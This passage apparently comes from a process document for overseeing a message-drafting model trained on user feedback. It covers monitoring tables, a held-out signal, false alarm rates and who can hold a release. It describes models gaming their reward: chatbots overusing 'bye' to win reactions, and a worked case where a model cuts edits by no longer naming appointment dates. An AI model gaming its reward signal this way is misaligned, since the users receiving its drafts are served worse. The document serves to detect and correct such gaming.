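| 300 random conversations | Every candidate | One serious harm, or the same new fault three times | Head editor |
| Discarded records | Weekly | Any category grows by a fifth | Data engineer, who can pause training |
| "Did the message do its job?" | Every three months | 3 points below the group on January's model | Head of product, who can stop training on the signals |

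The last question is the held-out signal, so nobody trains on it or gets a bonus for it. Two weeks after a draft, the company sends it to the 40,000 people on January's model and to 40,000 others. If a tenth reply, each group gives 4,000 answers, just enough to detect a fall from 70% to 67%.

The thresholds are starting points, so the company should first run the checks on two groups with the same model to see how often they raise a false alarm. Eight independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 34% of the time. Crossing a threshold therefore pauses a release and starts an investigation, but doesn't reject the model outright. The phrase threshold is reasonably sensitive, since the milder of Meta's two chatbots trained on heart reactions would have crossed it through its use of "bye".

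Anyone named in the table can hold a release, and the training team can't overrule them. Some OpenAI testers sensed that something was off, but the company gave more weight to good A/B results. In this process, the person who raised the concern must agree in writing that the team has explained it. None of the people in the table are paid based on the regenerate or edit rate.

Suppose a candidate model cuts the edit rate by a fifth and the abandonment rate doesn't change. The phrase "at a time that suits you" now appears in 2.4% of drafts, up from 0.9%, so the head editor reads fifty drafts that contain it and finds that the model has stopped naming a day for appointments. She holds the release, and the team adds requests with a definite date to the targeted tests, changes the reward so that leaving out the date counts as a failure, and retrains the model.
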